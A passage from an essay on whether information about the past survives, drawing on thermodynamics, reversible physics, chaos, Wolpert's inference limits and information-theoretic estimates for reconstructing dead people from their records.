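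In equilibrium, S_t equals S₀, so S_R equals S_T, and the past is exactly as hard to infer as the future is to predict. For example, an agent that knows the present state of the chain that flips one time in a hundred has 0.987 bits of uncertainty about the chain's state 100 steps ago, and the same amount about its state 100 steps from now.

Out of equilibrium the two differ, sometimes in a way that seems to contradict the sugar cube example. As sugar spreads through water, S_t rises above S₀, so S_R is smaller than S_T. Someone who knows that all the sugar began as a cube at the bottom of the cup can say roughly where any molecule started, but not where it will end up. But nearly all of that knowledge comes from the prior. Measuring the sweet water adds almost nothing to it, and doesn't reveal details such as whether the cube had a chipped corner.

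Rupprecht and Vural then worked out the retrodiction entropy for a group of particles released together at an unknown point. Random collisions jostle the particles, and an investigator later measures where they all are and infers the starting point. The outcome depends on the landscape they move through:

- On flat ground, the particles wander off and the information fades slowly.
- In a bowl, they roll towards the bottom wherever they started, and the information fades exponentially.
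- On a hilltop, the investigator loses some information at first, but the loss then stops.

The hilltop result looks surprising because the particles end up far apart. But the slope magnifies differences in starting position. A group released slightly to the left of the summit tends to roll left, and its distance from the summit grows by a factor of eᵏᵗ, where k depends on the steepness. The slope magnifies the effect of early collisions by about the same factor, while later collisions hardly matter. If D is the strength of the random motion and there are N particles, the investigator can always estimate the starting point with a typical error of about

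√(D / Nk)

even if the prior gives no help. In a bowl, the starting difference shrinks by the same exponential factor while new collisions keep disturbing the particles, so the noise soon hides it. The formula for the hilltop requires a slope that gets steeper for ever. On a real hill, the particles would eventually reach the plain, where they would start to mix.

Rupprecht and Vural also tested chaos, using the rule x → rx(1 − x) with different values of r. Dingle and colleagues had exact final values for the case r = 4, but Rupprecht and Vural's investigator knows only which of 500 small intervals contains the final value. For small r, every start leads to the same final value, so the investigator learns nothing about the start. As r increases, the system begins to alternate between two values, and the investigator learns which half of the possible starts contains the true one, which is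 one bit. The number of values then keeps doubling, and each doubling adds another bit.

These doublings come closer together until chaos begins at an r of about 3.57. The starting value is easiest to infer there, though the width of the intervals limits how precisely. As r rises further, chaos mixes the groups of starting values together again and the information mostly disappears in steps, except in narrow ranges of r where the motion becomes regular.

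### Whether every event leaves enough traces

These models fix the number of traces in advance. The philosopher David Lewis thought the real number was enormous. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he imagines that President Nixon presses a button to launch a nuclear attack, but a small miracle makes the signal vanish in the wire. There is no war, but the world still differs from one in which Nixon never touched the button. His fingerprint is on it, a tape has recorded the click, and the wire is slightly warm. Light carrying an image of his finger has left through the window. Removing every trace would take a different miracle for each kind.

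Lewis calls a set of conditions a determinant of a fact if, given the laws of nature, the conditions together guarantee the fact and all of them are needed. Earlier events rarely provide more than one or two determinants of a later one. A death has two, for example, when two bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. But later events, he suggests, usually provide a great many determinants of an earlier one. He calls this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination. A fingerprint that someone could have faked doesn't guarantee the earlier event by itself, but a determinant can also include signs that nobody had the means to fake it.

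Lewis compares the traces an event leaves to a wave spreading out from a point. Countless small samples of the wave would each be enough to work out what happened at the source. He admits that most traces are so faint, scattered or complicated that "no human detective could ever read them". This doesn't affect his argument, which only requires the traces to exist, but it matters a great deal to an agent that has to collect them. The light that left Nixon's window in 1974 is now more than 50 light years away, and no instrument sent from Earth could catch up with it.

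Lewis presents the asymmetry as plausible but not proven. He says it may hold only in our part of the universe, and that he doesn't know how it relates to the growth of entropy. Adam Elga examines that relation in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* and argues that irreversible processes such as cooling undermine Lewis's analysis. The problem is that the basic laws work equally well in both directions of time. If someone made an imperceptible change to the molecules in the room after Nixon pressed the button, then used the laws to calculate backwards, they would almost certainly get a history in which nobody pressed the button and the warm wire and the fingerprint formed by an enormous coincidence.

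Physical laws permit the traces of an event to arise by coincidence, without the event, though no sensible person would believe such a history. Traces that an ordinary investigator could describe therefore don't guarantee that the event happened. An agent that rejects the coincidence is relying on prior knowledge about what kinds of past are likely, which usually works very well. To do without that knowledge, it would need the molecules' exact positions and motions.

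In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, Cleland (2002) draws on Lewis to defend sciences such as geology and palaeontology against critics who called them inferior because they can't test their hypotheses in controlled experiments. According to SERC's *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, a short statement of Cleland's view, historical scientists instead look for a "smoking gun", a trace that makes one hypothesis a better explanation of all the evidence than its rivals. If an event leaves far more traces than investigators need to identify it, they can still identify it after most of the traces have disappeared.

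Geologists found such a trace for the extinction of the dinosaurs. A thin layer of clay from that time contains unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Quartz grains with fractures typical of a violent impact then strengthened the case for an asteroid, which geologists could make without a record of the day itself.

The philosopher Derek Turner was less optimistic. He replied to Cleland that natural processes often destroy traces, and that scientists sometimes know enough about those processes to tell that the evidence needed to answer a question is probably gone. Lewis's asymmetry could hold for the universe as a whole and still leave palaeontologists with no traces they could use. The models above suggest that whether enough traces survive depends on the event. An asteroid impact spreads debris over the whole planet within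 days, so it leaves an enormous number of separate traces early on. The colour of one animal's skin affects far less, and most of what it does affect decays quickly.

### The colours of dinosaurs

Turner used dinosaur colours as an example of something scientists would probably never find out. Fossils usually preserve hard parts such as bones. Sober and Steel list physiology and behaviour among the features that typically don't fossilise, and colour seemed to belong with them. Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs* explains that for decades scientists assumed pigments hardly ever survived, and that the few known examples came from invertebrates. Artists gave dinosaurs anything from drab reptilian greys to the colours of tropical birds.

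The palaeontologist Jakob Vinther looked for melanosomes, the tiny sacs that hold the pigment melanin, instead of the pigment itself. The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* reports that even his supervisor was sceptical at first. In 2008, he and his colleagues published evidence from a fossil feather with dark and light stripes. Popular Science's *How we finally figured out the color of dinosaur feathers* recounts that only the dark stripes contained melanosome-like structures. This counted against the idea that the structures were the remains of bacteria, which would have had little reason to grow only there.

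The scanning electron microscope made this possible, because it shows the shape of objects far too small for an ordinary microscope. It had existed for decades, and the fossils for far longer, but researchers also needed a way to infer colours from shapes, which living animals provided. Smithsonian Magazine's *Colorful Plumage Began With Feathered Dinosaurs* describes a later study that compared melanosomes from 181 living animals with those from 13 fossils, including dinosaurs, to find out when different colours evolved. The fossil evidence revealed nothing about colour until researchers learned the forward map from colour to melanosome.

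The record is incomplete and some of it is disputed. NC State's *True Colors* (2015) raises the possibility that the structures identified as melanosomes could be impressions of microbes that covered the feather, some of which also make melanin. Even if they are melanosomes, they reveal only melanin's contribution to the feather's color. Melanin produces blacks, greys, browns and reds, and helps create metallic sheens, but a canary's yellow comes from a different kind of pigment. A patch of fossil feather without melanosomes could therefore have been white or yellow.

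Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, accepts that he lost his bet, but argues that the case matters less to the wider debate than it seems to. One recovered record is weak evidence about the rest, since we notice the questions that a new method answers and overlook those it leaves open. He also finds it hard to state a rule that would have stopped him from making the bet without also forbidding reasonable predictions of failure. His mistake was about which traces existed. The claim that sweet water doesn't reveal the shape of the sugar cube dissolved in it is better supported, because we can explain how cubes of many shapes produce water that no available measurement can tell apart. Even so, we could still learn the shape of a particular cube if somebody had photographed it before it dissolved.

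## Whether reversible physics preserves the past

No available instrument can determine the shape of a sugar lump after it has dissolved in a cup of water, but the information may still exist. Lumps of different shapes release their molecules from different places. If the laws of physics never turn two different arrangements of matter into the same one, the cups of water and their surroundings must still differ in the exact positions and motions of their molecules. An agent that knew all of those positions and motions could calculate the lump's original shape.

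The strongest physical objection to the argument against recovery is that reversible physics preserves the past. If it does, an agent with complete evidence about the present will only ever have one past that fits it.

### Laplace's intellect

The idea goes back to the intellect Laplace imagined, discussed in the second section, which knew every force and position in nature. In *Essay on probabilities*, he wrote that a molecule in the air moves as regularly as a planet and seems less regular only because of our ignorance.

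His model was astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would delay it and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in April 1759, though it did so in March. The same laws also work backwards, and astronomers have used them to identify a comet that terrified Europe in 1456 as an earlier visit.

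Determinism alone doesn't guarantee that the past can be worked out from the present, as Sober and Steel pointed out. Imagine a world with only three possible states, A, B and C. Under one law, A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. A second law is the same except that C stays as it is. Both laws are deterministic. If the world is in state C now, the first law implies that it was in state A two steps ago, but the second allows any of the three.

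To preserve the past, a law must also be one-to-one, meaning that different states always have different successors. The logistic map isn't, because it sends 0.35 and 0.65 to the same number. Under a one-to-one law, n possible pasts lead to n different presents, so the conditional entropy of the past given the exact present is zero.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, deterministic physical theories are usually deterministic in both directions of time. Leonard Susskind, a physicist at Stanford, goes further, teaching that proper laws of physics are reversible and so preserve the distinctions between states, according to The Theoretical Minimum's lecture summary *Entropy and conservation of information* (2013). Scientific American's *Will the Universe Remember Us after We're Gone?* reports that he calls this the "minus-first law" because he considers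 it more basic than Newton's first law or the conservation of energy.

A reversible, deterministic system with finitely many states repeats a fixed cycle, like the lamp that alternates between red and green, so its exact state always remains evidence about its past. This is consistent with the previous section, in which information about the past faded exponentially, because the theorem behind that result covers systems that keep moving at random among their states.

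### Reversible laws

In classical mechanics, the complete state of a group of particles is all their positions and velocities. An agent can work out where the particles came from by reversing every velocity in its calculation and applying the usual laws of motion. The calculated particles will then retrace their paths.

Different starting points lead to different physical states even when friction is involved. Balls rolled across a carpet from different places can all stop at the same spot, and their final positions then don't reveal where they started. But friction turns each ball's motion into heat, leaving a slightly warmer track along its route, so the complete states of carpet, ball and air remain different.

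In a few cases, classical mechanics does not preserve the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one devised by the philosopher John Norton, in which a ball rests on the peak of a frictionless dome. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction. Because the laws also work backwards, a ball pushed up the dome at exactly the right speed would come to rest on the peak. Its state there would not reveal when it arrived or from which side. The example requires a perfectly smooth dome of an exact shape, and some philosophers doubt that it counts as a Newtonian system.

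Quantum mechanics describes a system by a state vector, written |ψ⟩, from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. When nothing measures the system, Schrödinger's equation turns its state at time 0 into its state at time t:

|ψ(t)⟩ = U|ψ(0)⟩

The operation U is unitary, so another operation, U†, exactly undoes it. Unitary operations also preserve the overlap ⟨φ|ψ⟩ between any two states. The size of the overlap is 1 when the states are physically the same and 0 when some measurement could distinguish them perfectly. Two perfectly distinguishable pasts therefore lead to perfectly distinguishable presents.

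Measurement may interrupt this process. On the traditional account, measuring a system makes its state collapse at random to one of the possible results. Two electrons whose spins point in different directions can both give the result "up", which leaves their spins in the same state. If collapse is a real physical process, the laws aren't one-to-one, so the objection to the argument against recovery fails.

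According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few philosophers or physicists can take this kind of collapse seriously as a fundamental law. Some interpretations, including many-worlds, have no collapse. In many-worlds, every result occurs in its own branch of the universe and Schrödinger's equation always holds. The past is then recoverable in principle from all the branches together, but an agent inside one branch has no practical way to examine the others.

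Black holes are another possible exception. Horgan recounts in *Is “Information” Eternally Conserved?* how Stephen Hawking proposed in the 1980s that they destroy information, and how Susskind argued against him. Hawking conceded in 2004, and most physicists now expect the information to eventually come out in the faint radiation that black holes should emit. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, this would take about 10⁶⁷ years.

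### Why entropy still grows

If the laws preserve every distinction, it may seem odd that sugar dissolves and never reassembles. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, explains this with a simple reversible system called the baker's map. Its state is a point in a square, with coordinates x and y between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, each step is

β(x, y) = (2x − ⌊2x⌋, (y + ⌊2x⌋)/2)

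where ⌊2x⌋ is the whole part of 2x. This stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, like dough, then cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left.

In binary, the step moves the first digit of x to the front of y. For example, x = 0.1011 and y = 0.0110 become x = 0.011 and y = 0.10110. The baker's map keeps in y the digit that the Bernoulli map in the fourth section dropped, so moving it back to x undoes the step.

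Suppose an agent's instruments show the first ten binary digits of each coordinate, which divides the square into about a million cells. The agent knows only which cell the point starts in. At every step, an unknown digit moves into view at the end of x, and a known one moves out of view at the end of y. The entropy of the visible digits therefore rises by one bit per step. After 20 steps it reaches 20 bits, and the point could be in any cell.

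The exact laws have destroyed no information. The set of possible points still has the same total area, but it now consists of 1,024 strips, each as wide as the square and about a billionth of its height. (In classical mechanics, Liouville's theorem similarly guarantees that a set of possible states keeps its volume while its shape changes.) A second agent that knew only the 20 visible digits at this stage would learn nothing about the starting cell. It would have to read y to 30 digits to work out where the point began.

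In 1950, the physicist Erwin Hahn recovered information hidden in a similar way. Magnetic nuclei in a sample rotated together and produced a signal, which faded as small differences in speed put them out of step. Hahn then applied a pulse that placed the faster nuclei behind the slower ones, and the signal returned when the faster ones caught up. This worked because one pulse could act on all the nuclei in the same way. The more random disturbances accumulated, the weaker the returning signal was.

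Entropy can also seem to grow because an agent sees only some of the objects involved. Suppose a past event left a single bit, a, in a grain of dust. A passing particle of light carries a random bit, b, and the collision changes the grain's bit to a + b, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Anyone with both the grain and the light can subtract b and recover a. Someone with only the grain can't learn anything about a without b, which works like the key to a one-time pad and is moving away at the speed of light.

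### How precisely the agent would have to measure

To use reversibility, an agent would need a measurement of the present good enough to calculate backwards from. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every second as the agent calculates backwards, then an error of δ in the present becomes

δ × 2ᵏ

after k seconds. To reach one minute further back with the same final accuracy, the agent needs 60 more bits of precision. It needs them for every unstable direction, meaning every independent way of changing the state that the backward calculation magnifies at this rate. In the baker's map there is just one, because calculating backwards magnifies errors only in y.

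Sixty bits reduce the permitted error by a factor of about 10¹⁸. To know to within a millimetre where an object was a minute ago, the agent would have to measure the object's present position to within less than a millionth of the width of a proton. For two minutes ago, the permitted error would be far below 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which physicists doubt that ordinary ideas of distance still apply. Going back an hour would take 3,600 bits, or more than a thousand decimal digits.

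Errors in a gas grow much faster than doubling every second. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies a small error by a hundred or more, so each one requires at least six or seven more bits of precision. On this rough estimate, the agent would need tens of billions of extra bits per molecule to go back one more second.

An unbounded agent could do the arithmetic, but it can't supply digits that nobody has measured. Quantum mechanics sets a further limit, because under the uncertainty principle a particle can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum. The agent would have to find the system's quantum state instead, and no measurement can identify an unknown quantum state from a single copy. For example, if an electron is equally likely to be in either of two states with an overlap of 0.71, the best measurement identifies the right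 one about 85 per cent of the time.

The agent could learn more about the present state by measuring many copies of it, but unitarity prevents it from copying an unknown state. Suppose a machine could turn one copy of any state into two. The overlap between two states would then change from ⟨φ|ψ⟩ to ⟨φ|ψ⟩², because there would be two copies of each. Unitary operations can't change overlaps, which is also why they keep different pasts from merging. So ⟨φ|ψ⟩ must equal its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1. A machine can therefore reliably copy two different states only if they are perfectly distinguishable.

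Recovery is still possible in principle. If an agent only wants to know which of two perfectly distinguishable events happened, some measurement on the present world would reveal the answer. In general, however, the agent would have to measure everything the event had affected as a single system, including any light that had left.

### Catching the light

Escaping light is a problem even for an agent with perfect instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors because she notices the star Sirius. A month earlier, the light she saw was still outside the solar system, so nobody could have predicted her decision from the state of the solar system alone. Determining what will happen in one place a month from now would require knowing the state of everything within a light-month.

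Likewise, to calculate what happened in a room a century ago, an agent would need the present state of a region reaching 100 light years in every direction, because light from the room has already travelled that far. That light is out of reach, like the light from Nixon's window. The agent could try to catch whatever leaves from now on, but some of it would be neutrinos, which mostly pass straight through the Earth.

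Some people have suggested online that superintelligences elsewhere in the universe could catch the light and return it in exchange for the same service. They argue that if there were enough superintelligences, each could recover at least the last few thousand years of its own planet's history.

Physics would allow a distant observer to send back a picture of Earth's past, but doing so would be slow and difficult. Light that left the Earth 2,000 years ago is now 2,000 light years away, so a reply sent from there today would take another 2,000 years to arrive. A telescope at that distance would have to be about 130 times as wide as Neptune's orbit to resolve details one centimetre across in visible light. It would also record only events that happened outdoors under a clear sky.

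Such a picture would be an ordinary trace, like a fossil, and might be enough to identify a particular event. But to reverse the physics, the distant agents would have to surround the Earth, catch nearly everything that left it and preserve its quantum state, because in the dust grain example a + b is useless without b. Nobody has found evidence that such agents exist.

Another suggestion is that space closes on itself, so escaping light would eventually come back. Astronomers have looked for the repeated images of distant regions that a small enough closed universe would produce, and have not found any.

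A machine that could look directly into the past would avoid the problem. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain paths that return to their own past, but nobody knows whether the real universe allows them. If it does, the agent would have a new source of evidence. That would contradict the assumption that nothing else correlated with the target reaches the agent, but it wouldn't show that the agent could have found the answer by thinking alone.

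Simulating every universe with simple laws, as Yudkowsky imagined, wouldn't recover the information carried away by the lost light. Every history consistent with what the agent knows would match its surroundings equally well, so the agent would be left with the same candidates it started with.

### Chaos and superintelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue that there are limits on what any intelligence can do. It considers an agent with arbitrarily large computation and memory that is still subject to the laws of physics. The agent could have little advantage over humans at an easy task such as noughts and crosses, which people already play almost perfectly. It could also have little advantage at a task too hard for anyone to do well, and the paper argues that predicting chaotic systems is often such a task.

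Their main example is the weather. Simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten they are less accurate than the historical average for the place. Each doubling of measurement precision extends their useful range by only the same small amount. Heninger and Johnson say the most precise measurement ever made, of the electron's magnetism, has nine significant digits, or about 30 bits. That would cover half a minute in a system whose errors double every second. The best atomic clocks are more precise, at about 18 digits, but even those 60 bits would cover only a minute.

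Heninger and Johnson accept that an agent can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as the average rainfall in July, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In some systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

Their argument is about the future, and it applies to the past only where the agent has to calculate backwards from the present. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they have written records of it from centuries ago and geological evidence from much earlier. Ebtekar uses this example to show how records differ from predictions, and traces the difference to a special starting condition of the universe. Someone who reads an old logbook doesn't have to calculate the air's motion backwards, so chaos in the atmosphere since then doesn't stop them from learning what the weather was.

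Readers of the essay objected that it combined two separate claims, because a superintelligence can fall well short of omniscience and still be far more capable than people, for example if it can do the work of trillions of experts at once. Others replied that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict everything, because it can control things instead. Farmers who can't predict a drought, for example, can still build a reservoir. Heninger had used pinball as an example of chaos, and one reader pointed out that a good player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it.

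Chaos can even make control easier. A chaotic system magnifies small deliberate pushes as well as small errors, so an agent that keeps measuring it and correcting its course can steer it with very little force. If the agent stops, the errors grow again.

These are good replies about the future, but they don't help with the past. An agent that wants to know tomorrow's temperature in a room can install a thermostat and set it to 20 degrees. Nothing it does now will make yesterday's temperature 20 degrees, or reveal whether it was. Control does help with events still to come, because the agent can set up cameras and thermometers to record them.

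### Agents inside the universe they study

A real superintelligence would be part of the universe, whereas Laplace described his intellect as though it looked at the universe from outside. A memory of M bits can represent at most 2ᴹ states. If the world consists of that memory and N bits of other matter, it can have up to 2ᴹ⁺ᴺ states, so the memory can't fully describe every state the world might be in. An agent could still store the full state of a much smaller system, or of a world regular enough for a short description.

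David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved a different limit, which doesn't depend on storage. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, introduced a general model of anything that observes, predicts or remembers, and called it an inference device. Let u be a complete history of the universe. Because the device is part of the universe, u determines both of the following:

- The setup X(u) is how someone has prepared the device, including the question it is to answer.
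- The conclusion Y(u) is the device's answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no.

Let Γ(u) be the fact that someone wants to know, such as which number a die showed yesterday. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" In other words, in every possible history where X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise

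For the die, the device needs a reliable setup for each of the six numbers. A camera that filmed the table and someone who can check the film would normally be enough.

Wolpert proves that for every device there is some fact it can't infer. The proof uses the device's own conclusion, Y, which is either 1 (yes) or −1 (no). To infer Y, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion no?" Whichever answer it gives, the correct one is the opposite, so a correct answer would require Y = −Y, which is impossible for 1 or −1.

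In a deterministic and reversible universe, the question can be about the past rather than the present. Suppose the device will give its answer at noon today. Running every state of the universe in which that answer is yes back to noon yesterday gives a set of states, H. The question is whether the universe was outside H at noon yesterday. If the device says yes, the universe was in H, and if it says no, the universe was outside H, so either answer is wrong.

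Unlimited computation doesn't help, because the proof makes no assumption about how the device reaches its conclusion. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, notes that the result holds even for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer. It also holds if the universe is finite and has no chaos, or if signals can travel faster than light. Building more devices and an overseer to choose among them doesn't help either, because the collection counts as a single device and has its own question that it can't answer.

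Wolpert also proves that two devices can't both infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will say yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will say no. Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different, so at least one of them must be wrong, even if both are superintelligences.

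The theorems rule out a device guaranteed to answer every possible question, but they don't prevent a device from answering most ordinary ones. Wolpert says the limits often don't matter, because people usually want to know particular facts. He proves that for any fact with at least two possible values, there is a device that infers it. This result is about mathematical functions, so it doesn't show that anyone could build the device, or that anyone could recover the result of a die roll whose traces are inaccessible.

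The questions that a device cannot answer correctly in these proofs are about its own answer, or about the answer of another device that is trying to infer it. If someone asks a superintelligence who wrote an anonymous letter, its answer does not change who the author is. Even the question about H is easy for anyone else, since a bystander who hears the device say yes at noon knows that the universe was in H the day before.

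## Reconstructing a dead person

The question of who wrote an anonymous letter has one right answer, but people disagree about what would count as a superintelligence bringing the letter's author back to life. Some would accept a computer model that talked and behaved like her. Others would require every memory, and some would say that no copy could be her. The argument against recovery depends on the assumption that success means identifying the actual target. People who propose reconstructing the dead often relax that assumption without saying by how much.

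In *Indirect Mind Uploading*, Almond (2006) treats reconstruction as a search through possible minds. A mind chosen at random would be nothing like the dead person's. Limiting the search to minds that could have developed in her surroundings rules out medieval ones, but a random choice from the rest would still be a fictional person of the twenty-first century. Each recording of her rules out more candidates, so Almond suggests carrying an audio recorder and wearing a small camera for as much of one's life as possible. A computer refines its model of her mind until the model reaches "an acceptable standard", then runs it past the moment of death.

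Almond expects a reconstruction to closely resemble the original person. He asks the reader to imagine someone whose mind is consistent with having said everything the reader said over many years, with the same pauses and gestures. Such a person would surely resemble the reader in speech and manner. The argument is weaker for anything the reader never expressed, because minds that fit the same recordings may differ in every other way.

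### Running history again

Jacob Cannell's *Resurrection through simulation* (2012) applies the idea to everyone at once. A future AI would simulate part of the Earth's history forwards and make the simulation match all surviving evidence, mainly scanned brains and the contents of the internet. Cannell holds that the simulation would bring the dead back to the extent that it retraced their actual thoughts, memories and emotions. If a person's brain had been preserved and scanned, the scan would fix the exact state that the simulation had to reach at their death. Covering history up to 2012 would take about a hundred billion simulated brains.

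Cannell considers the objection that nobody can simulate even the weather more than a few weeks ahead. He replies that the AI would be filling gaps in a partly known past, which is easier than predicting an unknown future. He adds that the AI would not have to reverse the motion of every atom, because a mind takes far less information to specify than a planet. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the surviving evidence leaves only one way to fill the gaps.

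Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, breaks the process into six steps:

1. An advanced AI collects all available data about the past, from written sources and video to brain scans and archaeological finds.
2. It simulates human history from known starting conditions and steers towards known outcomes. Homer has to write the *Iliad*, for example. The AI generates people who left almost no trace at random, or includes them only as background characters.
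3. Whenever a simulated person dies, it saves the state of that person's mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and supplies only their effects.
5. At the end, it has approximate models of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
6. It moves these models into a second simulation, an afterlife that may match their religious expectations, and gradually teaches them about the real world.

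Turchin argues that simulating everyone together is more efficient because one piece of evidence bears on many minds. For example, if a town had a tower, all its citizens knew about it. But a fact that everyone knew doesn't help distinguish one citizen from another. Turchin accepts that the data quickly become scarcer for earlier centuries, and that some things will stay unknown, such as whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father.

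Forcing a simulation to agree with the evidence is also hard. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* proposes changing some parameters and restarting whenever the simulated life departs from the real one. Reproducing one of the person's social media posts word for word at the right moment would be strong evidence of success. But at roughly one bit per character, a 140-character post contains about 140 bits, so if the wording were left to chance, it would take around 10⁴² runs to produce that post once.

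The AI could avoid this by steering the simulation towards the post, but then the match wouldn't be evidence that anything else was right. The AI would have to hold some posts back as a test, as the scientists in *That Alien Message* did with most of their first grid. If the simulation also produced those posts, it would probably be a good model of how the person wrote, though it could still be wrong about whatever she never wrote down.

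### Counting the bits

If someone's records supplied one useful bit every second for thirty years, they would supply about 950 million bits. Sandberg (2012), in *How many persons can there be*, gives several estimates of how many bits an agent with unlimited computing power but no access to the brain would need to reconstruct the person. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to collect that many at one bit a second.

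| What the estimate covers | Bits | Time at one bit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Five personality traits, each to the nearest 1 per cent | 33 | 33 seconds |
| Genetic differences from a standard human genome | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 5 years |
| Memories stored over a lifetime (a low estimate) | 10⁹ | 32 years |
| Synapses, if each is either strong or weak | 10¹⁵ | 32 million years |
| Which neurons connect to which | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 730 million years |

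The last figure comes from counting possible wiring diagrams. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which form 5 × 10²¹ pairs, and about 10¹⁵ synapses distributed among those pairs. The logarithm of the number of possible arrangements is 23 petabits, or 23 bits per synapse.

People reveal information slowly. Sandberg estimates that the average person's email amounts to about 41 bits a second, much of it automatic header text, and that all the body's muscles together produce at most a few kilobits a second. He calculates that even at 10,000 useful bits a second, recording enough to specify a brain to within a generous margin of error would take 63,377 years. He concludes that reconstructing a brain from outside looks infeasible.

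But the number of possible wiring diagrams overstates what the agent has to find out. Sandberg's total includes every way of connecting the neurons, and nearly all of these would not work as a brain. The agent already knows how human brains develop, so it only has to resolve the entropy that remains given that knowledge. The human genome shows how much such knowledge can help. It contains about 1.5 gigabytes, but on Sandberg's figures about 20 megabytes can record how one person's genome differs from a standard one. If brains vary in a similarly limited way, the agent might recover a particular brain from relatively few measurements, as compressed sensing recovers a sparse target.

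The figure of 950 million bits may also be misleading, because bits about one part of a mind can't replace bits about another. Sandberg points out that once an observer has seen someone's verbal habit, further repetitions add little information. Years of video could contain more than enough information to determine how a woman walked and laughed, and still not show what she thought of her marriage.

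*AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)*, an account of a conversation among friends, suggests that the answer depends on how many independent ways people can differ. Its author imagines that people might grow from, say, 400,000 basic settings with a few possible values each. With four values each, 800,000 bits would specify a person, so 950 million bits would be more than a thousand times what the agent needed. Human traits might have hidden connections like those in some Pokémon games, where players can work out from a monster's speed whether it has a rare colouring. The author also considers the opposite case, in which major parts of a person vary independently and never appear in any record. These could include dreams the person never mentioned and conversations that mattered only to a friend who has also died.

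One online author guesses that a person with a large digital footprint could count as recovered if a future society made between a thousand and a million plausible copies, but admits that the figure is completely made up. The guess implies that the person's records leave out only 10 to 20 bits of information. Twenty independent yes-or-no secrets, each equally likely to go either way, would account for all 20 bits. The guess is more reasonable if a copy can get many secrets wrong and still count.

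### How many errors to allow

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, calculates how much information a copy needs if it may contain errors. Someone first chooses a distortion measure, d(x, x̂), which gives a number for how bad it is to produce x̂ when the truth is x. If the average distortion must not exceed D, the copy needs at least

R(D) = min I(X;X̂)

bits of information about the original, where the minimum covers every way of producing copies that meets the limit. By the data processing inequality, an agent with fewer than R(D) bits of evidence about the person can't meet the limit by any method.

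For example, suppose a person consists of 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way, and the distortion is the fraction that the copy gets wrong. Then

R(D) = 1,000 × [1 − h(D)]

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no question, as in Fano's inequality. A perfect copy needs 1,000 bits. A copy with 100 errors needs at least 531, and one with 250 errors needs 189. A copy with 500 errors needs none, because tossing a coin for every fact would do as well.

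These minimums assume that someone designed the evidence for reconstruction, and nobody writes a diary that way. A diary that states 531 of the facts leaves 469 to guess, and the copy will get about 234 of them wrong. An ideal 531-bit summary would reduce the errors to about 100.

Sandberg makes a similar calculation for brains. He assumes that two brains with 90 per cent of their connections in common belong to the same person, because many brain diseases go unnoticed until a few tens of per cent of the neurons in the affected area have died, though he notes that losing certain small areas can have large effects. This assumption reduces the information required only from 23 petabits to 20. Specifying where each connection goes takes about 23 bits, so allowing a tenth of them to be wrong saves only slightly more than a tenth of the total.

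In the discussion of his essay, Cannell replies that Sandberg considers only highly exact recreations. Cannell expects the most important information to be in the inner voice, the stream of silent sentences in a person's head, which is very compact. That would make it easy to store, but Cannell notes that people speak only a fraction of it aloud, so the agent would have to infer the rest.

Ten years earlier, in the mailing-list message *Re: Reanimating life*, Sandberg (2002) had used a much looser standard. He suggested that a simulation would be good enough if it resembled him more than any other living person did. It would then have to be among the closest billionth of possible minds, which takes about 30 bits. He estimated that an ordinary life leaves about 6 × 10¹¹ bits of evidence, so almost anyone would qualify.

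This standard is weaker than it sounds. In the example with 1,000 facts, a typical stranger matches the person on 500, and the closest of a billion strangers would match her on about 595. A copy that got 600 right would pass, even though it was wrong about two-fifths of the facts. The standard would be stricter if she had an identical twin, because the copy would have to be more like her than the twin was.

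So one author's two definitions of "close enough" require 30 bits and 20 petabits. We can't choose between them mathematically, because the distortion measure is an input to the theory. The friends in *AI Reading Group Thoughts* disagreed in the same way. One thought that other people's reports and a blog would be enough. Another wanted the connectome, the full map of connections between neurons, and was willing to guess the rest, because people recover from strange dreams and might also recover from a few wrong details. A commenter doubts that any universal standard exists and would let each person decide which traits to preserve. That works for someone who leaves instructions, but most people who have died didn't leave any.

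Some people would exclude details that had no effect from the target, as one participant in the 2015 exchange did with the die rolls. Another commenter on the reading group's conversation remembers the faces of people at the gym the day before, and asks whether anyone could reconstruct that memory or whether it is too unimportant to count. The reply is that it would be fine to wake up without many such small memories.

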